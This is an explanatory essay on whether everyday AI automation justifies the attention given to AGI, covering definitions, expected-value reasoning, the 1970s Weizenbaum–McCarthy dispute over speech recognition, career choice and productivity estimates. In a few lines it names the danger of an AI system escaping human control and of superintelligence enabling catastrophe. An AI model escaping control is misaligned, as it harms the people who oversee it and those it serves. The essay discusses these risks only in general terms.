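# Is near-term automation worth enough to justify the attention given to artificial general intelligence?

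## What exactly is being weighed against what?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does many small jobs for people, such as transcribing speech, sorting mail and filling in forms. Several large companies are also trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. An assistant that saves an office worker ten minutes a day frees up about 2% of an eight-hour day. A system that could do the worker's whole job would take over the other 98% as well, and could do the same for most people who work at a desk.

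People have long disagreed about whether saving ten minutes or so on a task can justify the risk and work involved in pursuing AGI. Some think automating everyday tasks such as dictation, driving, clerical work and chores is worth too little to justify a large risk to society or a lifetime of work. Others think modest gains add up over the years and across many users. Some people reject the question because they think neither the case for AGI nor the case against it ever depended on such tasks.

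### The terms

Near-term automation is the use of existing AI, or modest improvements on it, to do tasks that people now do. Meeting transcription and self-driving taxis count, and so would an agent that handles a firm's invoices from start to finish.

AGI has no agreed definition. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for AI that would rival the human brain and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reporters later learned that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different definition, under which AGI means systems that can generate at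 least $100 billion in profits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. The choice among them matters because two wordings of the target in one survey of AI researchers produced median predicted dates 69 years apart.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) treats AGI as a combination of high autonomy (acting without supervision), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). This definition helps show what AGI would add to the automation of single tasks. A chess program, for example, is superb at one thing but has no generality, while a chatbot that waits for each instruction has generality but little autonomy. For "full" AGI, Aguirre requires a system to match top human experts in essentially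 every cognitive task, which no single human does.

Transformative AI is AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly this way in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared his definition with three later ones and judged all four somewhat ambiguous. Karnofsky's, for instance, doesn't specify what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution, and another uses the phrase "radical changes" without defining "radical". Forecasters often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth as the threshold.

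AGI refers to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to what happens to society once people use it. Years may separate the two. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in ordinary products and from measurable social change. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. Software can spread faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months of its release.

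The boundary between near-term automation and AGI has become hard to draw, because companies now sell one general model for both kinds of work. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* recommends the model, released in September 2026, for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. It also reports that Astra helped prove a theorem about prime numbers. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 240 of each other, and the new proof lowers that figure to 186. We can still ask what each use is worth, but it is much harder to ask what each costs, because nobody can divide the cost of training such a model into a calendar part and a mathematics part. A customer who pays for help with forms also helps to pay for the next, more capable model.

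### Three kinds of attention

"Attention to AGI" can mean the money and talent that go into building it, work on guarding against its dangers, or public and political discussion of it. People who complain that AGI gets too much attention often don't say which they mean.

Trying to build AGI takes by far the most money. The journalist George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that the pursuit of AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment. Guarding against AGI includes research on making systems do what people intend, outside testing of models, and drafting laws. Public discussion of AGI also has effects. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, an AI infrastructure programme announced at the White House in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state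 regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives passed that year.

An argument against building AGI can also be an argument for guarding against it. Aguirre argues that governments should prevent the construction of AGI because it endangers civilisation and because AI tools could deliver the benefits without it. The measures he proposes are all ways of guarding against AGI: accounting for the computing power that developers use, capping it, making developers strictly liable for harm, and regulating the most capable systems most heavily. Each takes skilled people and years of work. Anyone who accepts that AGI is too dangerous to be worth its benefits therefore has a reason to put more effort into guarding against it for as long as others are still building it.

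Hanna and Bender, by contrast, regard AGI as a vague label that lets companies escape accountability, and they object to people who would drop other socially useful pursuits to develop AGI or to protect against it. If they are right that the label refers to no particular technology, the case for protecting against AGI weakens along with the case for building it. A critic's reasons therefore matter more than the critic's hostility to AGI, since a critic who believes AGI is dangerous has reason to support protective work.

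### Expected value and marginal value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It lets us compare a sure but modest gain with an unlikely but large one. The marginal value of an effort is what one more unit of it adds to the total achieved.

Suppose fifty teams are improving clerical software and are certain to produce 100 units of benefit in total. Another two hundred teams are working on a long shot that has a 10% chance of producing 2,000 units and will otherwise produce nothing. The expected value of the long shot is 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 units, twice that of the clerical software. A new team would add 1 unit if it joined the clerical work. If it joined the long shot, where two hundred teams have already solved the easier problems, it would raise the chance of success from 10% to 10.01%, which is worth 0.0001 ×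 2,000 = 0.2 units. The new team would therefore do five times as much good in clerical software, even though the long shot is more valuable overall. If only a handful of teams had been working on the long shot, the new team might have raised its chance of success by half a percentage point, which would be worth 10 units and make the long shot the better choice.

A government deciding whether to allow a technology at all has to weigh its total value against its total risk. A graduate choosing a career, or a foundation with one more grant to give, needs to estimate how much one more worker or grant would change that value or risk. They also need to ask what would have happened without them, since a person who takes a job that an equally able candidate would have filled adds little.

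Whether a task is "worth little" depends on how value is defined. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines a system's value as the difference it makes to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with its absence. Ruan distinguishes this from price and output. The price of an abundant digital good can approach zero while its benefit is immense, and a scarce input can command a high price while making people worse off. By this definition, a cheap dictation program could be worth a great deal to somebody who cannot type.

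### The argument in steps

The case against treating everyday tasks as a reason to pursue AI runs as follows.

1. The everyday tasks that AI takes over are worth little.
2. Pursuing their automation exposes society to a large risk, or uses up careers that could have gone to something better.
3. A small benefit does not justify a large risk or a wasted career.
4. Therefore these tasks do not justify the pursuit.

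Anyone who grants the premises has to grant the conclusion, so the disagreement is about the premises and about how much the conclusion covers.

Premise 1 is most naturally read as a claim about total value, while the part of premise 2 about careers depends on marginal value. The two can differ, as in the example of the teams. Automated driving might be worth a great deal to the world but still be a poor choice for one more engineer if thousands of good engineers already work on it. An unglamorous task that everyone has neglected might be worth a career even if its total value is smaller.

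The part of premise 2 about risk holds only if automating everyday tasks requires building AGI or leads to it, because the large dangers that critics have in mind come from AGI rather than from tools such as dictation software. One model now does both kinds of work, which makes the link plausible but doesn't prove it, since a company could in principle stop at a model that is good enough for forms and calendars.

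The conclusion is also narrow, because it concerns only one reason for pursuing AGI. Someone who wants AGI to cure diseases can accept all four lines of the argument. The conclusion doesn't count against protective work either, which premise 2 supports.

### How speculative is AGI in December 2026?

People who would rather focus on present-day problems often call AGI speculative. They may mean that it is impossible, that nobody has built it, or that nobody can say what would count as building it.

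*Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026) argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would mean modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Opponents reply that brains are physical systems, and that a computer can in principle do whatever a physical system does. Much of what is at stake does not depend on who is right. If software came to do most desk work, the effect on jobs and incomes would be much the same whether or not the software had general intelligence in the essay's sense, and many of the dangers would remain even if it did not.

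Others believe that AGI is already here. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. One serious candidate, ARC-AGI-3, gives an AI agent unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organisation that runs the benchmark warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the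 term, uses Astra and says that it works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do alone.

The record in mathematics and physics is harder to dismiss. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. The computer-checked version shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?" In a survey a year earlier, a quarter of the experts had put the chance of AI solving any Millennium problem by 2040 at 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues. Two months after OpenAI's solution, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported solutions to two problems in black hole physics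 and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours.

AI models also have real weaknesses, though lists of them go out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) lists humans as better at keeping long tasks on course with high reliability, genuine novelty, knowing the limits of their own competence, learning from few examples and physical action. The computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof and the new theorem on prime numbers make "genuine novelty" hard to keep on that list, at least for mathematics. Vision was a clear weakness in the middle of the year. On the image puzzles of *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which include counting regions and tangled loops, three human participants averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Both companies have since released stronger models. Memory is also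 a weakness. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compared models with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, scored GPT-5 at 57% and identified long-term memory storage as a critical deficit. Astra can now keep searchable notes during long coding sessions, which works around part of that problem.

Success on set problems is also weak evidence that AI can do whole jobs. The evaluation group METR measures the task length, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an AI agent fails half the time. By May 2026 the best models had exceeded what the available tasks could measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also explains that an eight-hour result would not mean AI can do every job, because the test tasks come mostly from software and related fields, have clear criteria of success, and resemble what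 a new hire with no background knowledge could do. Agents did worse on messier tasks.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work, because it tests whether agents can complete entire freelance projects. The best score was 2.5% when the index appeared, and by mid-2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* put the newest model at 41.3%. The projects are a restricted sample of remote work, as the industry analyst Dion Hinchcliffe cautions in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), so this figure is not the share of the world's jobs that AI can do. A model that fails at nearly six in ten of these projects does not do almost all cognitive work as well as people do. AGI in that sense is still speculative, because nobody knows whether or when the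 remaining failures will disappear. But anyone with a subscription can already use general-purpose AI that can do a good deal of expert work.

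## Are everyday tasks worth a life's work or a large social risk?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued against automating everyday tasks in a 1972 article and a 1976 book, before any AI could do them well. One of his examples was a machine that could understand speech. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he was disturbed that people responded to it as if it understood them.

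### Weizenbaum's case against speech recognition

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum argued that the direct effects of any pervasive technology are "as nothing" beside its side effects. His example was the microscope, whose direct effect was to let people see very small things. Seeing microorganisms made the germ theory of disease possible, and the idea of a continuous chain of life prepared the way for Darwin's theory. Both theories weakened the authority of the Church, which nobody in the mid-seventeenth century could have foreseen. If Weizenbaum was right, counting the minutes a machine saves leaves out most of what matters about it.

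Weizenbaum expected some of the worst side effects to come from very large programs. A team writes such a program over many years, and most of the team has left by the time it comes into use, so nobody understands the whole. Users can't change it much without breaking it, and they can't give it up because too much depends on it. Officials go on acting on its output while nobody feels responsible for "what the machine says". He had military systems in mind, such as the programs that selected targets in Vietnam.

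In 1972, Joseph Weizenbaum gave speech recognition only a few lines, asking whether its main use would be spying on private communications. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he turned this worry into a rule about which research to refuse. He called some projects obscene, meaning that the act itself was wrong whatever its results. His examples were connecting an animal's brain to a computer and letting a computer act as a psychotherapist. He also wanted researchers to avoid projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, unless they met a pressing human need that nothing else could readily meet. Speech recognition was his example of a project that did not meet such a need.

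Weizenbaum saw no pressing human problem that a machine able to follow speech would solve, and he reasoned that only governments and a few very large companies could afford one. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide that summarises his example, the machine might be too expensive even for a large hospital, but the US Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and others might use it to monitor telephones. Tapping a telephone still required a person to listen to each call, and the machine would remove that limit. Weizenbaum saw no reason to advise his students to work on the project, which ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was funding.

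The project's supporters listed its benefits. In an ARPA-sponsored report, Rein Turn (1974) pointed out that people can speak to a computer while moving about or in total darkness, and that any telephone could become a computer terminal. Most of these are conveniences, but the telephone terminal would have mattered more because hardly anybody had a computer at home in 1974.

### The quarrel with McCarthy

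John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". In a draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his viewpoint hard to pin down. McCarthy also disagreed about the cost of speech recognition, which he expected to fall once the programs worked, and he thought household uses might follow. He objected to the rule that an invention should be judged by the problems people had already identified, since nobody had invented the telephone that way.

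McCarthy also accused Weizenbaum of saying that the Defense Department funded speech research in order to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied it in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He had written that the project's chief sponsor saw it as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield". He himself had forecast that governments would use the finished technology for snooping. To support this forecast, he cited a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was intercepting virtually all cable, telex and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States, and sorting them by computer. He concluded that telephone calls escaped only because computers could not yet recognise speech.

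Within days McCarthy answered with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He gave way on some points and offered to leave the Defense Department out of it. His main worry was who would decide which research was acceptable. He wanted a definition of "obscenity" and asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure he wasn't guilty of it. He thought that people who wanted the power to approve or forbid research would find Weizenbaum's vocabulary useful. McCarthy also questioned the assumption that the effort could easily have gone to something better. Weizenbaum had written that people could instead choose safe cars, decent television, good housing for everyone and comfortable mass transport. McCarthy replied that saying so without argument presumed a great deal about technology, economics, justice and taste.

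Two reviewers responded more calmly. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) agreed that machines able to interpret speech might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible, but added that they might also relieve millions of office workers of the mindless job of transcribing other people's words. Given the history of invention, he did not share Weizenbaum's "confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous". In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan thought Weizenbaum's rule excluded too much, because research on energy, communication, transport or almost anything else interesting enough to apply in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects.

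Buchanan's objection defeats the part of the rule about unforeseeable side effects. Side effects that nobody can foresee may turn out as well as the microscope's did, so they give no reason to refuse the work. Irreversibility is a better reason for caution, because it prevents people from correcting their mistakes. But Weizenbaum's case against speech recognition needed neither idea, since he foresaw the harm and named the people who would do it.

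### What people did with speech recognition

Weizenbaum's forecast about cost was badly wrong. When ARPA's project ended in 1976, its best system, Harpy, could recognize just over a thousand words. Today an ordinary phone takes dictation in dozens of languages at no extra charge. Doctors use speech recognition to write up consultations, and office workers use it to transcribe meetings. Deaf people read live captions of lectures and calls, and people who can't use their hands control a computer by voice. The technology did meet a pressing need for these last two groups, and some of those people already had that need in 1976.

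His forecast about spying came true. In 2015, reporters used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to describe how the NSA turned recorded calls into rough, searchable text. Some American prisons and jails run inmates' calls through software that transcribes them and flags chosen words. In 2019, Apple, Amazon and Google faced complaints after the public learned that human reviewers had listened to recordings from their voice assistants.

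The fall in the price of speech recognition put dictation on everyone's phone and also made it affordable to transcribe millions of calls. Spying accounts for a small share of the technology's use, whether measured by users or by hours. That doesn't settle whether the technology was worth having, because we have no common unit for comparing the benefit of captions to a deaf student with the harm to a dissident whose phone call is transcribed. It does show that Weizenbaum missed most of the technology's value, although he predicted its misuse correctly.

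Weizenbaum rejected the argument that useful by-products justify military research. In a student newspaper interview, ben-Aaron's *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), he mentioned a colleague who had suggested that a new Pentagon computing programme might give us television sets that change channel by voice command. Weizenbaum compared this with justifying research on germ warfare by the antitoxins that might come out of it, and said that anyone who wants antitoxins should work on antitoxins. The advice is sound where the useful product and the harmful one need different work, but it doesn't help much with speech recognition. A laboratory that wanted only to caption lectures for deaf students would still have had to develop a reliable way to turn sound into text, which wiretappers also need.

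### Does the danger come from the task?

Someone who rejects an everyday use of AI as dangerous has to show that the danger comes from that use. One way to check is to imagine a tool that does only that task and ask whether the danger remains.

The objection to speech recognition applies even to a narrow program, since a machine that could only turn speech into text would still let a government search millions of calls. Weizenbaum's objection to computer psychotherapy also applies to narrow programs, because he feared that any such program would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, agreed in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) that a computer would make an unsuitable psychiatrist or judge. He called this a technical judgment rather than a moral one, since a computer would share too little culture with the people it dealt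 with. If Kuipers was right, better machines could reduce the problem, but they would not answer Weizenbaum's objection.

Automating clerical work has its own, smaller dangers. Around 1960 Weizenbaum helped to design a computer banking system for the Bank of America, which he described to ben-Aaron as the first in the United States. He recalled that the number of cheques was growing so fast that the banks might have had to decentralise without computers, but with them they could carry on much as before. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his book's more general claim that computers arrived in time "to entrench and stabilize social and political structures". He may have been right about the banks, but he gave no evidence that decentralised banks would have served people better, and a missed chance to reform banking would not justify giving up the technology.

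A program that only fills in forms does not pose the dangers that now trouble critics most, such as an AI system escaping human control. A critic who cites those dangers as a reason not to automate forms also needs to argue that doing so brings more general AI closer. One such argument is that revenue from automating paperwork helps fund the next model, but its strength depends on whether investors would have funded that model anyway. Refusing to automate such tasks may also achieve little. Companies now sell transcription as one ability of a general model, so an engineer who declines to work on dictation reduces neither the risk of wiretapping nor the wider danger.

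### Is a dull task a poor use of a career?

Whether it is worth spending a life on getting machines to take dictation or sort the post depends on how much time the tool saves, how many people use it, and how much sooner they get it because of one person's work. The complaint that nobody should do so often rests on the dullness of the task, which is a poor guide to value because people are usually glad to be rid of dull work. The engineering can be fun, though that is no better a guide. Weizenbaum's banking system had to read cheques that customers had crumpled in their pockets, and he remembered solving such problems as "a whale of a lot of fun".

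Suppose a tool will eventually save ten minutes a day for 100 million people. That comes to a billion minutes, or about 16.7 million hours, every day. A career of forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years takes 80,000 hours. To repay its own hours, the career has to bring the tool forward by

80,000 ÷ 16.7 million ≈ 0.0048 days,

which is about seven minutes. If it brought the tool forward by a whole day, it would repay itself more than two hundred times over. Certainty isn't necessary either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing the tool forward by five days has an expected value of slightly more than seven minutes.

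The 100 million users won't all adopt the tool on the first day, but the calculation doesn't require them to. If the tool arrives a day early and spreads at the same pace as it otherwise would have, every user gets it a day early, whether they adopt it in the first year or the tenth. The calculation fails if something other than finishing the tool determines when people can use it. For example, finishing the software a month early helps nobody if the phones that can run it won't be on sale for another year.

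Saving as many hours as it takes is also a low standard for a career. Many other careers would meet it, and a person choosing between two careers needs to know which does more good.

### Who gets the time, and what do they do with it?

Saving ten minutes on a task rarely gives the user ten more minutes to use. Someone who dictates a letter has to read it through and correct the mistakes. Some of the remaining time comes in pieces of a few seconds, too short to use, and some goes into writing more letters, which other people then have to read. The table shows how discounts for these losses, and for work that others would have done anyway, change the result. The discounts are invented but not unreasonable, and each row includes those from the rows above it.

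| Assumption | How far the career's work must bring the tool forward |
|---|---|
| Every saved minute counts | 7 minutes |
| Correcting errors takes half the saved time | 14 minutes |
| People use only a fifth of the remainder well | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| Others would have done 99% of the career's work anyway | 4.8 days |

The argument holds in the first three rows, where a forty-year career has to bring the tool forward by only an hour or so. The last row requires 4.8 days, which is harder to meet. Suppose that 2,000 engineers spend their careers on the tool and together bring it forward by twenty years. Each accounts for about 3.7 days on average, which is too little. If 1,000 engineers achieved the same result, each would account for 7.3 days, which is enough. After realistic discounts, then, whether a career spent on a small everyday saving is worthwhile can depend on how crowded the field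 is.

Who gains from the saved time can affect whether it is a benefit at all, as well as how large the benefit is. At eight hours a day, 16.7 million hours is the work of about 2.1 million people. Employers might let their staff go home ten minutes early, ask them for more work in the same day, or employ 2.1 million fewer people. The total is the same in every case, but a typist who loses a job has not gained any hours worth having. Lederberg hoped that freed transcribers would move on to more creative responsibilities, and recognised that such a change would put a heavy burden on social institutions.

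The value of automation also depends on who uses it. In 1972 Weizenbaum dismissed airline reservation systems and computerised hospitals because they served a tiny and mostly affluent part of society. An hour saved probably matters less to a frequent flyer than to a nurse working double shifts. But unequal benefits can raise the total. For example, a deaf student may get far more out of captions than ten minutes saved a day.

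### Would somebody else have done it?

A person's counterfactual contribution, the difference they make compared with what would have happened without them, is usually much smaller than what they appear to achieve. It also depends on what the person who would otherwise have got the job does instead.

Speech recognition shows how widely contributions can vary within one field. In the 1970s, many researchers wrote detailed rules about the sounds and grammar of English, while a group at IBM used statistical methods that learned from recorded speech. The field later adopted the statistical approach, and much of the improvement after that came from faster computers, more recordings and general advances in machine learning. A few of the people who developed the statistical methods may have brought modern dictation forward by years, while someone who spent twenty years on hand-written rules may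 not have brought it forward by even seven minutes.

In 1972 Weizenbaum called "if I don't do it, someone else will" a thoroughly immoral position, and he told ben-Aaron that as a principle it would justify anything, including murder. The comparison is not quite fair to a speech researcher. A murderer wrongs the victim even if another murderer was waiting, but the researcher builds something that other people may or may not misuse, so it matters more whether not doing the research would prevent any of the misuse.

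Still, people who excuse their work by saying that someone else would have built the machine seldom apply the same reasoning to its benefits. If a replacement would have done 95% as much, the engineer is responsible for 5% of the harm and 5% of the benefit. An engineer who disowns the wiretaps on these grounds can't claim the full value of the captions.

The premise that others will do the work anyway may also be false. Skilled people are scarce, and a project will slow down if enough of them avoid it. Weizenbaum remarked in 1985 that progress might be somewhat slower if concern among computer scientists were widespread and deep. If they all join because they assume the others will, the project gets its staff, and the assumption looks correct only because they all made it.

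### Michael Nielsen's doubts

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, spent much of 2011 to 2015 working on AI and wrote a free online textbook on neural networks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), he says he began to doubt in the second half of the 2010s whether he should have been doing that work. He considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI, and taking the textbook offline. He thought it would be short-sighted to do any of these without first investigating the underlying questions, and the essay is part of that investigation.

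Everyday tasks hardly come into Nielsen's reasons for concern. He worries that deeper understanding gives individuals and small groups more power both to do good and to destroy. He fears it will eventually produce "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group with ordinary resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. He expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to make this happen sooner. Making such a system obedient would not remove the danger, because it might obey a doomsday cult. He writes that he would probably leave the worry to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon.

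Nielsen admits that much of this rests on intuition, and that people are entitled to ask for a detailed argument. He suspects that physicists and chemists take such dangers more seriously than economists do because their training gives them a sense of how much power is hidden in matter, while economists have a better sense of scarcity. So his essay is weak evidence about the size of the danger, but it is more useful as an account of how believing in the danger changes the choice of a career.

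In the career calculation, every minute by which the tool arrives sooner counts as a gain. For someone who shares Nielsen's view, speeding up general AI by a minute also brings the danger a minute closer, leaving others less time to prepare. The large multiplier that made a tiny advance look so valuable then increases the harm as well. Both the benefit and the harm are smaller if someone else would have done the same work. Taking the textbook offline, which Nielsen describes as a symbolic action, would have made little difference to AI because readers could have learned the same material elsewhere.

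Nielsen quotes an objection to any attempt to sort safe work from dangerous work. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are everywhere so closely related that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". Speech recognition supports this, since captioning and wiretapping use the same technique. But the two techniques in Nielsen's own case are less closely related. Improving a program that can only fill in forms does almost nothing to hasten a recipe for ruin. An engineer who improves a general model's form-filling by improving its reasoning may well hasten one, and many engineers do such work at companies that sell one model for both paperwork and research.

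## How much does near-term automation add to economic output?

An AI assistant that frees 2% of an office worker's day adds less than 2% to economic output, because many workers have nothing for it to do and firms spend money on buildings and machines as well as wages. To estimate what savings on single tasks add to the whole economy, most economists who work on AI use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978.

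### Hulten's theorem

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. By Hulten's theorem, when some activity becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly

share of the economy affected × average cost saving.

If filling in forms accounts for 1% of the economy and software cuts its cost by 30%, TFP rises by 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%. The people and equipment that used to fill in forms can now make other things, and if markets work well, what they make will be worth about as much as they cost. Economists like the theorem because they can apply it without knowing how an economy's industries fit together, but it is an approximation that works best for small savings.

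For AI, economists usually split the two factors into four. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares two such estimates, lists them as the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of those tasks where using AI is profitable, labour's share of costs, and the productivity gain per task.

### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of this kind, and one of the lowest. Acemoglu calculated it by multiplying figures from other researchers' studies.

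1. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated which tasks language models could speed up substantially. Weighted by wages, about 20% of US work qualified.
2. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that automation would pay for itself in 23% of exposed work. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy's tasks.
3. In one experiment, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by about 40%. In another study, an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support agents by about 14%. Acemoglu averaged the two and got a labour saving of 27%.
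4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total cost is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.
5. The gain in TFP is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years.

Acemoglu regards 0.66% as an upper limit because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where success is easy to measure and the same action usually leads to the same result. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. Allowing for smaller savings on these tasks lowers the estimate to below 0.53%, equivalent to cutting the average saving by about a fifth.

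Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed since. In June 2026 he told Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that he expects TFP to rise by about 0.55% over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks. GDP would rise by 1% to 1.5%, more than TFP, because firms invest more when productivity goes up. He said that for truly huge gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI".

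The US economy produces over $30 trillion a year, so even Acemoglu's figures imply an extra $300 billion to $450 billion a year by the end of the decade. That is a small percentage of GDP, but it is enough money to count against the claim that everyday tasks are worth little.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but sets aside the most important channels. The complaint is partly fair. Acemoglu says that his result holds only as long as AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, but people who quote the 0.66% rarely repeat that condition. Step 2 is also weak because Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system, and used the costs of the time. A general model that a firm can rent by the month makes many more tasks worth automating.

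### The same formula with other inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) and got a median estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's 0.66% covers ten years, so their estimate is about ten times as large. They used studies that rate much more work as exposed to AI, expected falling computing costs to make more of it worth automating, and allowed for larger savings on each task. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and raises them one after another. The values below the first row are round numbers chosen to show how the formula can produce a result this large.

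| Assumptions | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Labour's share of cost | Labour saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 53.5% | 27% | 0.66% |
| More tasks exposed | 60% | 23% | 53.5% | 27% | 2.0% |
| More of them worth automating | 60% | 50% | 53.5% | 27% | 4.3% |
| Larger savings, slightly higher labour share | 60% | 50% | 57% | 40% | 6.8% |

None of the changes in the table is extreme, but together they multiply the estimate by ten. Exposure alone can be defined in very different ways. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and counts none of it otherwise.

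Time savings per task are much larger in usage data than in experiments. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025), researchers had the company's model Claude estimate, from a sample of conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional without help. The typical task took about a fifth of the time with AI. The researchers calculated that labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster if use of the models spread through the economy over ten years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) draws on field trials and firm data that imply time savings of roughly 26% to 36%.

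People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, which explains part of the gap. The conversations also don't show how long someone spent checking and correcting the result, and Claude may be wrong about how long the work would have taken. But even if the 80% saving is right, replacing Acemoglu's 27% with it raises the ten-year gain only to about 2%. The number of tasks for which firms actually use AI matters at least as much as how well it does each one.

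### What happens when workers use AI

The economist Alex Imas's running review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, covers research up to March 2026. Most of the controlled studies in it find productivity gains, some of them large.

The customer-support study that Acemoglu used followed 5,172 agents at a large software firm as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. Less experienced agents resolved 30–35% more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained hardly anything. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, nearly 5,000 software developers completed about 26% more code changes with an AI tool. The share of their builds that worked fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that some were guessing and checking.

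Other studies found either no gain or a loss. METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. With the tools of early 2025, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Management consultants worked 25% faster with GPT-4 on tasks that suited it, but on a task that didn't, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without it. In Kenya, 640 small-business owners tried an AI adviser for five months, with no significant average effect on revenue or profit, though the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones got worse.

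In one of the largest trials, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or screening with AI support. With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers rather than 262, with no increase in the rate of false alarms. Only the saved readings enter Hulten's formula directly, though the additional cancers found are probably the more important result.

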